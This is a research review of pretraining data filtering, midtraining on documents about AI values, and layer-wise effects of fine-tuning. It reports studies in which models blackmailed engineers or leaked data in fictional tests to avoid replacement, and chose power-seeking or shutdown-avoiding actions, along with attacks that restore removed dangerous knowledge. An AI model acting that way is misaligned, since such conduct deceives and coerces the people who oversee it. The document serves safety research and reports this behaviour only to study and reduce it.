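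They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version and showed no apparent loss of knowledge in other subjects.

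The filtered models also resisted relearning the removed knowledge through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to turn its activations for harmful text away from their original directions. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

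Filtering did not stop the models from using a passage containing the answer when the prompt included one. None of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied such a passage.

All of this evidence is about behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues came closest to examining the model's internals with an attack that altered activations at five depths, from the first layer to near the last, to make the model answer correctly. The attack was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions but failed on the harder version. They suspect it brought out general tricks for multiple-choice tests, and they do not settle how a lack of knowledge shows up inside a network.

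Slow relearning does not prove that a model lacks the information, as *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) later showed, partly with the *Deep Ignorance* models. Filtering may also be less durable in other kinds of model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the effects of filtering could be reversed relatively easily in the models studied.

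### Filtering single tokens

Filtering out whole documents also discards unrelated text when a document is only partly about the unwanted subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while trying to preserve biology. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. More than three-quarters of all documents contained at least one medical token.

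They therefore filtered tokens in two ways. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens, but training ignores its errors in predicting them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the compute. With document filtering, it did only as well as one trained with about a 30th. The figure of 7,000 depends on extending the trend below the smallest model, because the models span only about two orders of magnitude in compute. Exam results also suggest that filtering weakened medical ability. The filtered models scored near chance on questions from two medical exams but kept their scores on subjects outside biology and medicine.

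Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to produce scrambled middle-layer activations on text about an unwanted subject. In the largest models, undoing the effect of removing tokens from the pretraining data took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing RMU. However, in models with up to 521 million parameters, waiting until 40% of the way through pretraining to start filtering made it about ten times less effective.

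The largest of these models is still small. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger ones might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from examples in the prompt.

### What a filtered network still represents

Rathi and Radford provide the most direct evidence of what filtering pretraining data removes from a model's internal representations. Linear probes distinguished medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered ones, and the difference in accuracy shrank as the models grew. But probes were much worse at distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease in the token-filtered models. They ran this second test only on models with 61 million parameters.

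The filtered networks seem to still separate medical tokens from other tokens but lose many of the distinctions within medicine. Rathi and Radford think this separation remains because the model can distinguish tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't, which takes no understanding of medicine. A probe for medical tokens in such a network may therefore be detecting unfamiliar tokens instead.

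After token removal, a model's rough knowledge of medicine was enough for it to learn to refuse medical questions. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. On new medical questions, the model trained with token removal refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

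### Recognition or ignorance

Li and colleagues found that a model needs toxic text in its pretraining data to be easy to control, while Rathi and Radford found that a model can be easier to control when the unwanted text has been filtered out. Both can be right because the tasks differ. Insults consist mostly of ordinary words, so a model trained only on clean text can still produce them, and the OLMo-1B trained this way scored 41.4 on ToxiGen before steering. Because filtering doesn't remove the ability to insult people, the model has to recognise insults to avoid them. A medical question contains words that were rare in the filtered model's training data, and the model can refuse simply because they are unfamiliar.

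O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction between propensities and knowledge. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests are propensities, which don't require precise information. Scientific facts come from a small share of documents, and a model that never reads those documents can't easily reconstruct them. They also tested models from an earlier project that had filtered out harmful text in general, and these models weren't consistently more resistant to fine-tuning attacks. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to filtering text about misaligned AI, although misalignment seems closer to a propensity.

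The distinction is plausible but still a hypothesis, because the experiments on toxicity and on dangerous knowledge used different models, filters and tests. A direct test would separately filter toxic text and biological text from the same corpus, then measure both recognition and skill for each.

Removing knowledge from a model can also make it harder to control. A model that can't tell neurology from infectious disease can learn to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to refuse one field and answer the other. A model that lacks a dangerous fact may still use it when someone puts it in the prompt, so it also needs to recognise the danger. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped with this. Because circuit breaking acts on a model's activations for the dangerous subject, the filtered model's activations for such text must still have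 been distinct enough for the method to work.

### Larger tests and the question of depth

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of Li and colleagues' idea with much more data. Sam, Goyal and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, over 20 times as much text as Li and colleagues used. One model was trained only on safe text. The others were also trained on altered versions of harmful text, starting at the beginning of pretraining or after 20% or 60% of it. The alterations included rewriting passages to explain why they were harmful, turning them into requests with refusals, and, for some models, inserting a tag that marked harmful content.

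With ordinary text generation, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe, and the models given the altered text starting 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest. This supports the view that removing all harmful content can backfire. However, the result does not replicate the 4chan experiment, because the altered text also taught the models to refuse, which raw 4chan posts do not do.

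Sam and colleagues also trained probes to separate safe from harmful web text. The probes separated the two most clearly in models that had read the altered text from the start, especially when it included the tags. These models were the safest only with a search method that discards continuations likely to lead to the tag, not in ordinary generation. A clearer internal concept helped when the control method used it, as steering did in Li and colleagues' models.

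The probes read the first layer, the 13th (near the middle) and the last. The trends were similar at all three depths, and the separation was clearest in the last layer. In the models with tags, this may be partly because the last layer has to predict the tag.

The other studies provide little evidence about depth. Li and colleagues pooled their probe results across all layers, and Rathi and Radford reported the best layer for each model. To label medical tokens, Rathi and Radford used SAE features from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, 74% of the way through the network, because later layers tended to have better features. Merullo and colleagues started from middle-layer activations, but their maps run from there to the output, so they also depend on later layers. Changing the pretraining data in these experiments altered what probes could read from the network, but there is no sign that the effect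 was greater in the middle layers than elsewhere.

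## Training on documents about values and AI conduct

Developers can also add text about AI to a model's training data, such as news reports, research papers or stories in which an AI system faces a difficult choice and acts well. The idea is that a model learns from such text how AI assistants tend to behave, much as it learns how lawyers tend to write. Fine-tuning then trains the model to play an assistant, and in situations the fine-tuning examples don't cover, the model relies on what it learned earlier about how assistants behave. If most of the AIs in its training data deceive their makers, the assistant may turn out deceptive too. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by lying to them or resisting shutdown.

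Bayes' rule gives a simplified picture. Let $c$ be a character that the assistant might have and $D$ the fine-tuning examples:

$$P(c \mid D) \propto P(c)\,P(D \mid c)$$

The earlier documents set $P(c)$. Suppose there are two candidate characters, one honest on principle and one that lies whenever it benefits from lying. Lying brings no benefit in ordinary chat examples, so both characters would give the same answers. If documents have moved the odds between them from 1:1 to 9:1 in favour of the honest character, the odds stay at 9:1 however many of these examples follow. But if one example contains a lie that benefits the speaker, which the honest character would tell 1% of the time and the other 50%, that example alone changes the odds from 9:1 to 9:50.

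Real networks don't do this calculation exactly. But if they do it approximately, documents should matter most when the fine-tuning data is ambiguous, and a few fine-tuning examples that clearly contradict the documents should outweigh them.

### Pretraining on stories about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens and midtrained on another 50 billion. The baseline was trained on ordinary web text. For the second model, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs chose an action and explained why. The action was misaligned in one model's documents and aligned in the other's.

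The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a scenario and offered an aligned action and a misaligned one that would help the AI gain power, avoid shutdown or reach some other goal. Articles on AI safety were the source of 2,671 questions, and the synthetic documents covered scenarios like those, with about 2,800 documents per question. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks, and the researchers wrote no documents for them. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning.

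| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The result on the held-out textbook questions matters most, because a model could have memorised answers to the article questions from thousands of documents about the same scenarios. However, the textbook questions have the same format as the article questions and similar themes.

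The evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment is weaker. The model that read about misaligned AIs did no worse than random guessing, which would give 50%, and it did no worse than the baseline on the held-out questions. The drop after filtering is better evidence that ordinary text about AI does some harm.

All four models then went through the same fine-tuning, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. With a system prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the baseline chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, and the model trained on aligned-AI documents did so on 9%. Without that prompt, fine-tuning made the model trained on aligned-AI documents slightly more likely to choose the misaligned action. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety data, which covered toxic or dangerous requests but not deception or power-seeking.

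After fine-tuning, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the baseline, with or without the system prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that it had learned a clearer concept of misalignment, which fine-tuning could then suppress, as in the 4chan experiment. But some models given such documents only late in training stayed more misaligned after fine-tuning.

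Adding the aligned-AI documents late in training also worked. One model was trained on them only in midtraining, the last 9% of training before fine-tuning, and another only in an extra billion tokens at the very end. Both were trained on about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as the model that had the documents throughout. Before fine-tuning, late documents changed the models' choices more than documents spread over the whole run. After fine-tuning, it was less clear which timing worked better. The model that had the documents throughout made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that had them only at the very end.

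The average score on seven ability tests fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were included throughout training, and to 47% with either late schedule. Some losses in the first condition were larger, with accuracy falling by 11 points on both ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Each condition had a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

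OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model. One copy was trained on 340 million tokens about aligned AIs, another on as many about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. All three were then trained to reason on mathematics and code, without any safety training. On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. On more realistic chat tests, the two copies trained on the documents mostly scored similarly, and both did as well as or better than the third. On agent tests, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

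If documents about bad AIs help as much as documents about good ones, the model can't simply be copying the characters it reads about. OpenAI suggests that both kinds make alignment failures more salient, so the model learns good behaviour faster from later training. This would also explain the odd result from Tice and colleagues, but neither group has tested it directly.

### Value statements from the start of pretraining

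*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) found that timing mattered more. The researchers wrote a constitution, a document setting out the values they wanted, and had another model write short first-person reflections in keeping with it. They inserted these into about 10% of the pretraining documents. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half was harmless. They trained one model with 3 billion parameters on the reflections throughout 500 billion tokens of pretraining, and another on the same reflections only near the end.

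The model trained on the documents from the start followed the constitution better than the model that saw them only late in training, and it made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, whereas the late model and the baselines ranked learning and creativity highest. The late model resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, at least as well as the model trained on the documents from the start.

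Late insertion may therefore be enough for some behaviours and not for others. The early model's advantage on the dilemmas was 19 points in the main experiment and about 4 points in a smaller one with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Two experiments can't show whether model size or the amount of text caused the difference. The gains also shrank when the researchers fine-tuned with the original answers from public datasets instead of answers in the same reflective voice.

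Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, used much simpler reflections. They split the pretraining text into segments of up to about 100 words and added a verdict after each one, either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category. Their main model had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. It recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for a model that learned to give these verdicts only in fine-tuning, though its precision was slightly lower (95% against 98%).

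They also built an artificial medical world to show why filtering alone may fail. The model's training text stated that certain drugs cause harmful effects but never included answers to questions about how to cause those effects. When an attacker wrote the first words of its reply, the model still answered 31% of these harmful questions, presumably by reversing the facts it had learned. With reflections, the rate was 8%.

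The habit was less durable when an attacker controlled the fine-tuning. After training on harmful examples, the main model complied with 7% of harmful requests when its provider mixed in 30 of the original fine-tuning examples and started each reply with the marker that opens a reflection. Without these two protections, it complied with 79.5%.

### The same fine-tuning, different values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly that training on documents can determine what a model learns from fine-tuning data that supports more than one interpretation. A model spec is a document that describes how a developer wants a model to behave. The researchers wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one justified them by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each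 on synthetic documents discussing a different spec, then fine-tuned both on identical conversations about cheese.

The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the fine-tuning was identical, the difference must come from the documents. Models trained on the documents but not fine-tuned on cheese showed the values less strongly, so both stages contributed.

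A more realistic experiment used the agentic misalignment test, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it and can prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking confidential data. Training on documents about a spec on self-preservation, followed by fine-tuning on simple conversations, reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations that included reasoning about the spec, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%.

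With the documents, the Qwen models needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data for a similar result. But in Qwen3-32B, enough fine-tuning on reasoning produced the same result. Both methods came close to zero, so the test could no longer separate them. In such cases, the documents may mainly reduce the amount of fine-tuning data needed, unless harder tests show a lasting difference.

What the documents explain also matters. The researchers started from a spec with five bare rules and made two longer versions, one with reasons for each rule and one with more detailed sub-rules. Both versions improved behaviour, but the reasons did more to stop the models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with the reasons and to 12% with the sub-rules.

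### Teaching reasons to Claude

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied similar failures in Anthropic's own models. They think Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests because its safety training was almost entirely chat, so when it was given tools and a dramatic situation, it fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one such test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

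Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in an average of 22% of cases across three tests. Training on about 30 million tokens of scenarios similar to the tests, in which the assistant behaved well, reduced the rate only to 15%. When the answers also reasoned about the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to 3%, and with 85 million tokens it fell to about 1%.

A dataset 28 times smaller, with only 3 million tokens, did as well. It consists of conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The model trained on this data also did better on a broader audit than the models trained on test-like scenarios, which suggests that the advice data taught something more general than how to pass the tests.

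The distance from the test can't explain this efficiency by itself. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for the model. Without this step, the model chose the harmful option 19% of the time, hardly less often than with no extra training. The two datasets differed in how their answers were written as well as in their subject, so part of the 28-fold efficiency gain may come from better answers. Because the advice data consists of conversations, the result supports teaching a model reasons, but it isn't evidence for training on documents.

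Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues also converted each set of documents into questions and answers with the same content to compare the two formats. Documents were better for teaching the model to recall the constitution and avoid inventing claims about it. The difference was less clear on open-ended questions about the model's values, which are closer to behaviour.

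They suggest that a model has already learned to absorb facts from documents, whereas a chat example may teach it only that the assistant says such things. Even after training on documents, their models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. A model can evidently learn what Claude's values are without fully adopting them.

### When the effects survive later training

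In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the benefits of the documents persisted through reinforcement learning. That training rewarded harmlessness, so it encouraged the same kind of behavior as the documents. Other studies used later training that was unrelated to the documents or conflicted with them.

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) chose to study compassion for animals because ordinary safety training hardly covers it. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on either about 2,500 documents or about 2,500 question-and-answer pairs that favoured animal welfare. They used 26 questions to score how well the models took animals' interests into account, and repeated the test after fine-tuning the models on unrelated conversations.

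| Unrelated fine-tuning examples | Documents | Question-and-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' large initial advantage was gone after 5,000 examples, which is very few by industry standards. The initial comparison was also unequal, because the model trained on documents learned from 5.12 million tokens and the other model from only 0.19 million. The documents may have done better simply because they contained more text.

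Some of the value remained after further training. In a separate experiment, a model trained on animal documents and then on 5,000 unrelated examples scored 55.7%, compared with 44.8% for a model whose documents had been about urban density. The animal documents also made the model more compassionate towards humans, although they never mentioned humans. Documents that described AI assistants as compassionate worked better than documents about animal welfare that didn't mention AI, as one would expect if the model was learning about an AI character.

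In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) give the most thorough account of when such effects break down. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns ships' crews to trading runs. The dispatcher can follow a charter, which favours qualified crews with the fewest recent runs, or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on up to a billion tokens of text about one kind of dispatcher or the other, then gave them general instruction training. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice.

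When the two motives then led to different choices, the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, acted on the one its training documents had described, as a smaller model did in the cheese experiment. It followed the charter 90% of the time after training on charter documents and picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time after training on profit documents.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The model with charter documents followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite training on 190 million tokens about it. The model with profit documents fell from 92% to 46%. In conversation, the first model could still recall the charter and endorsed it about as readily as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

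This isn't very surprising on the Bayesian picture, because the 2% of examples that carried information about which motive was right all favoured the same one. But the picture doesn't explain why both motives still weakened when the evidence was balanced, with 10% of the examples favouring the charter and 10% favouring profit. Direct demonstrations seem to count for more than descriptions, even when the demonstrations are evenly split.

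Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can fill gaps in fine-tuning. This time every fine-tuning example followed the charter, but the examples covered only five of its seven clauses. With charter documents, GLM-4.5-Air applied the other two clauses correctly 53% of the time, compared with 19% without them. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank when the documents described those two clauses without worked examples. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on documents about the rules of an invented programming language. Fine-tuning on some of the rules made the models follow the others less.

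The training method also mattered. In a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. With written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

Most of these results come from one training run per condition and a deliberately simple task, and AI companies may have better methods than the published ones. Even so, the failures are directly relevant to the main argument for midtraining, that it can make up for flaws in later training. Real fine-tuning data is likely to contain some examples that reward the wrong motive, and their share could plausibly reach 2%.

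O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to prepare a model for such flawed data. Their midtraining documents described a "quarantine" mode, marked by a new token, in which AIs may misbehave for research purposes. They then fine-tuned a model with 120 billion parameters to give risky advice in that mode and tested it outside that mode. It gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that wasn't trained on the documents, and it kept harmless habits from the same data, such as answering in German. But the method didn't work reliably in models with 30 and 550 billion parameters. Prompts that resembled the training prompts also brought back some of the bad behaviour, even without the token. A plain instruction to give harmful advice, added to the fine-tuning prompts and left out afterwards, worked better against risky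 advice and needed no midtraining.

### Do documents reach deeper layers?

All these results describe behaviour. Tice and colleagues leave probing and internal comparison of their models to future work. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why documents about the constitution work better than chat data.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh write that fine-tuning tends to affect only a model's later layers, which govern behaviour in particular contexts, and leaves the beliefs in earlier layers largely untouched. On this view, training on documents generalises better because it reaches the earlier layers. They made no internal measurements themselves, and cite *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zou and colleagues, 2024) for the claim about layers.

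That paper is about making models forget. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B to unlearn ten well-known concepts each, such as Harry Potter, and then restored parts of the original network to see which ones brought the knowledge back. They treat a feed-forward block's output as a weighted sum of stored vectors, with the weights, or coefficients, computed from the input:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\,v_i$$

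The recovery score compares the model's token scores with those of the original model. It is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error after restoration to the squared error before it, so a complete recovery scores 1. Restoring the stored vectors $v_i$ gave a score of less than 0.001 at any depth, while restoring the coefficients $m_i$ in just the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more. Unlearning had therefore left the stored knowledge almost intact and changed how the model retrieved it.

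This doesn't support the claim that training on documents reaches deeper than fine-tuning. Hong and colleagues never compared documents with conversations, and they didn't test which generalises better, although Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite them for that as well. Their unlearning data came from the kind of text used in pretraining, so if the experiment shows anything about documents, it shows that training on them can also mainly affect the last layers.

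The location of the effect is also uncertain. The coefficients in the last layers depend on what earlier layers compute, so restoring these coefficients can undo the effect of changes in much earlier layers. Hong and colleagues found that restoring the attention outputs also changed these coefficients, and that restoring attention alone from about layer 15 onwards, roughly the middle of the network, recovered part of the knowledge.

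Brazilek and Tidmarsh also cite *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025) for the finding that behaviour learned in pretraining outlasts behaviour learned in fine-tuning. This doesn't show which layers produce the behaviour, which might last because the model was trained on far more text in pretraining.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered a finished model with persona vectors from early in its training, which fits the idea that later training draws on characters the model already knows. But they studied ordinary pretraining, without documents about AI conduct, and did not compare documents with chat. The claim that documents reach deeper layers is therefore a guess based on models' behaviour, not on measurements of their internals.

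Researchers could test this by training two copies of one model on the same content and the same number of tokens, one in documents and the other in conversations. Kutasov and colleagues have already trained models on matching content in both formats. Researchers could compare the activations of such models layer by layer, then use patching to find which layers cause the difference in behaviour. They could also repeat the document training with all but the last fifth of the layers frozen, to see whether the benefits depend on changes to the middle layers.

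## Which layers fine-tuning changes and which of them matter

Comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning shows which layers changed most, but not which layers the model relies on or which changes produced the new behaviour. These can be different layers even in the two-layer network used earlier to illustrate backpropagation. One training step raised layer 1's weight from 0.5 to 0.524 and layer 2's from 0.2 to 0.23, and the output rose from 1.8 to 1.87, towards a target of 2.

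- Skipping layer 1 in the trained network lowers the output to 1.23, while skipping layer 2 lowers it only to 1.52. The network relies more on layer 1.
- Giving layer 1 its old weight back lowers the output to 1.845, and doing the same to layer 2 lowers it to 1.829. Slightly more of the improvement depends on the change to layer 2.

Experiments on language models measure one or the other, and both go by the name of importance.

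### Where activations change

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the released base and SFT versions of Mistral 7B and of four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose these families because the tuned versions had gone through SFT without preference optimisation. In the 64-layer OLMo 2 32B, CKA similarity between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 (88% of the depth), then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer.

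Fine-tuning moved the average activation by less than 1 unit in most layers and by more than 12 in the last few. This measure exaggerates the jump because it isn't scaled by the length of the activations, which also grows sharply near the output. Zhao and colleagues also predicted the next token directly from each layer's output. Accuracy was below 5% for the first 50 layers and then rose above 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They link this rise to task adaptation emerging late in the network. But middle layers give poor next-token predictions in untuned models too, so the test mostly shows where the output becomes readable.

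Billa studied a wider range of networks in 240 fine-tuning runs on models from 110 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Most were transformers, but they included a recurrent network and the attention-free Mamba. For each run, Billa measured how much the activations changed at the seven depths and fitted a straight line to the change against depth. The line sloped upwards towards the output in 189 of the 190 runs that did not specially control the size of updates.

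That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because a fifth of the 190 runs froze the lower half of the layers, which makes it almost inevitable that change is concentrated in the later layers. The slope can also be positive when the last layer isn't the one that changed most. In one run on Pythia-160m, the Procrustes distance from the original activations peaked at 1.18 at 40% of the depth and was only 0.57 at the last layer, but the fitted slope was positive because the earliest layers had hardly changed.

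How much the change is concentrated at the end of the network depends on both the architecture and the measure. The last layer accounted for 98% of the total CKA change over the seven depths in GPT-2 medium, 47% in Pythia-160m and 41% in BERT-base. In OPT-125m, essentially all of the CKA change was in the last layer, but in an ordinary next-token run the Procrustes distance at 90% of the depth was already about a quarter of its final value.

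In eight of nine models, the slope tended to be steeper when the new objective differed more from the pretraining objective. Billa measured this difference without any training, by comparing the gradients that the two objectives produce at the last layer. SFT keeps the next-token objective, so its slope might be relatively gentle, but these runs used Wikipedia sentences and included no instruction tuning or preference optimisation.

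### Giving every layer an equal step

Billa's rescaling of weight updates, the equal-step control, tests whether later layers change more only because their updates are larger. After each step, it sets the ratio of update size to weight size to $\tau$ = 0.001 in every layer:

$$W_\ell \leftarrow W_\ell + \tau\,\frac{\|W_\ell\|}{\|\Delta W_\ell\|}\,\Delta W_\ell$$

Suppose an early layer's weights have norm 50 and its update has norm 0.01, while the last layer's weights have norm 100 and its update has norm 0.5. The control multiplies the early layer's update by five, to 0.05, and divides the last layer's update by five, to 0.1, keeping the direction of each.

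The table gives the slope of the Procrustes distance against depth for two objectives. The first is the model's own pretraining objective, which is predicting masked words for BERT and the next token for the others. The second is SimCSE, a contrastive objective that trains a network to give matching texts similar activations and different texts dissimilar ones. The table also separates models that run attention and the feed-forward part in parallel, such as Pythia, from those that run them in sequence.

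| Model | Blocks | Pretraining objective: ordinary | Pretraining objective: equal-step | SimCSE: ordinary | SimCSE: equal-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.23 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.85 | −0.01 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.42 | −0.11 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
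| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.22 | Not tested |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.32 | Not tested |

In the small models, the concentration in late layers usually remained after the control when the blocks were sequential (10 of 12 combinations of model and objective), but rarely when they were parallel. At 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters, it remained in both designs and was steeper in the parallel model. This larger comparison covered only one model of each design and one objective, so it can't establish how the pattern develops in larger models.

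The contrastive results probably reflect the control more than the networks. Early layers get almost no gradient from SimCSE in the models that predict the next token, so rescaling turns mostly random updates into large ones. The control also changed some networks far more than ordinary training did, although Billa had chosen $\tau$ to keep the total change comparable. For Pythia-160m trained on next-token prediction, the distance at 40% of the depth was 0.96 with equal steps and 0.09 without them.

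Because every layer adds to the same stream, changes can accumulate with depth even when all layers get the same relative update. A slope that remains after the control therefore doesn't prove that late layers have some special property. The control does show that update size explains much of the late concentration in some networks and little of it in others.

### Tuning only the middle layers

Zhao and colleagues argue that alignment is localised in the middle layers, on the grounds that training only those layers works better than training all of them. They divided OLMo 2 models into five equal parts and added LoRA to one or more segments, keeping the number of trainable weights roughly constant. They tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

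| Model | LoRA on all layers | Best segments, by depth | Score with best segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% | 20–40% | 37.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 27% | 20–80% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 29% | 20–60% | 32% |

Training only the first fifth of the layers gave 22% in the 13B model and 25% in the 32B model. Training only the last fifth of the layers in the 1B model gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for training all layers.

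Only the 7B model gained much, and its trained layers were a single segment rather than the whole middle. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. If the researchers used all of them, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so chance could explain the 3-point gains in the larger models. The best segments also varied between models, and picking them after seeing the scores biases the results in the method's favour. Oddly, the 32B model did worse than the 7B one, which suggests that the training set-up left much of the larger model's ability unused.

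More importantly, GSM8K measures mathematics rather than values. The comparison closest to a test of values used ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements, and divided the 13B model more finely, into ten segments. Accuracy rose from 45.0% for the first segment to 47.7% for the fifth, then fell to 38.2% for the last. Zhao and colleagues read this as a broad plateau between 20% and 80% of the depth, but the segments at 60–70% and 70–80% scored 45.0% and 42.2%, no better than the first. All ten scores are below the 50% that guessing would give on a balanced choice between toxic and harmless.

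They also report that tuning the middle layers preserves earlier abilities better than tuning every layer. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. On a set of instructions, the 13B model's perplexity was 14.54 after tuning the middle layers and 14.70 after tuning every layer, a difference of about 1%.

The results support the conclusion that, in these models, training only the layers at either end works badly, and that layers that change little in ordinary SFT can be good ones to train. Even a large and repeatable gain wouldn't show that alignment is localised. A layer can be a good place to train a skill even if ordinary fine-tuning puts the skill elsewhere, just as edits to a fact can succeed at layers where causal tracing finds little sign of the fact.

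### Layers the model relies on

Li and colleagues compared change and importance more directly, using edge attribution patching to find the connections that fine-tuned models rely on. They fully fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2 0.5B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B to classify the sentiment of reviews, answer questions about a passage, and translate English into French, with two datasets for each task.

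Activations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The 400 most important edges clustered in a few layers, largely not the layers that had changed most. In the check described earlier, patching these edges reduced performance by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% for random edges. However, the paper reports no correlation between change and importance across layers, and the claim that they are largely unrelated rests on comparing their profiles across layers.

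The mismatch is less surprising than it looks because Li and colleagues measured how much the tuned model relies on a component, not whether fine-tuning improved that component. If layer 8 already recognised angry reviews before fine-tuning, the tuned model may depend on that layer even if fine-tuning didn't change it.

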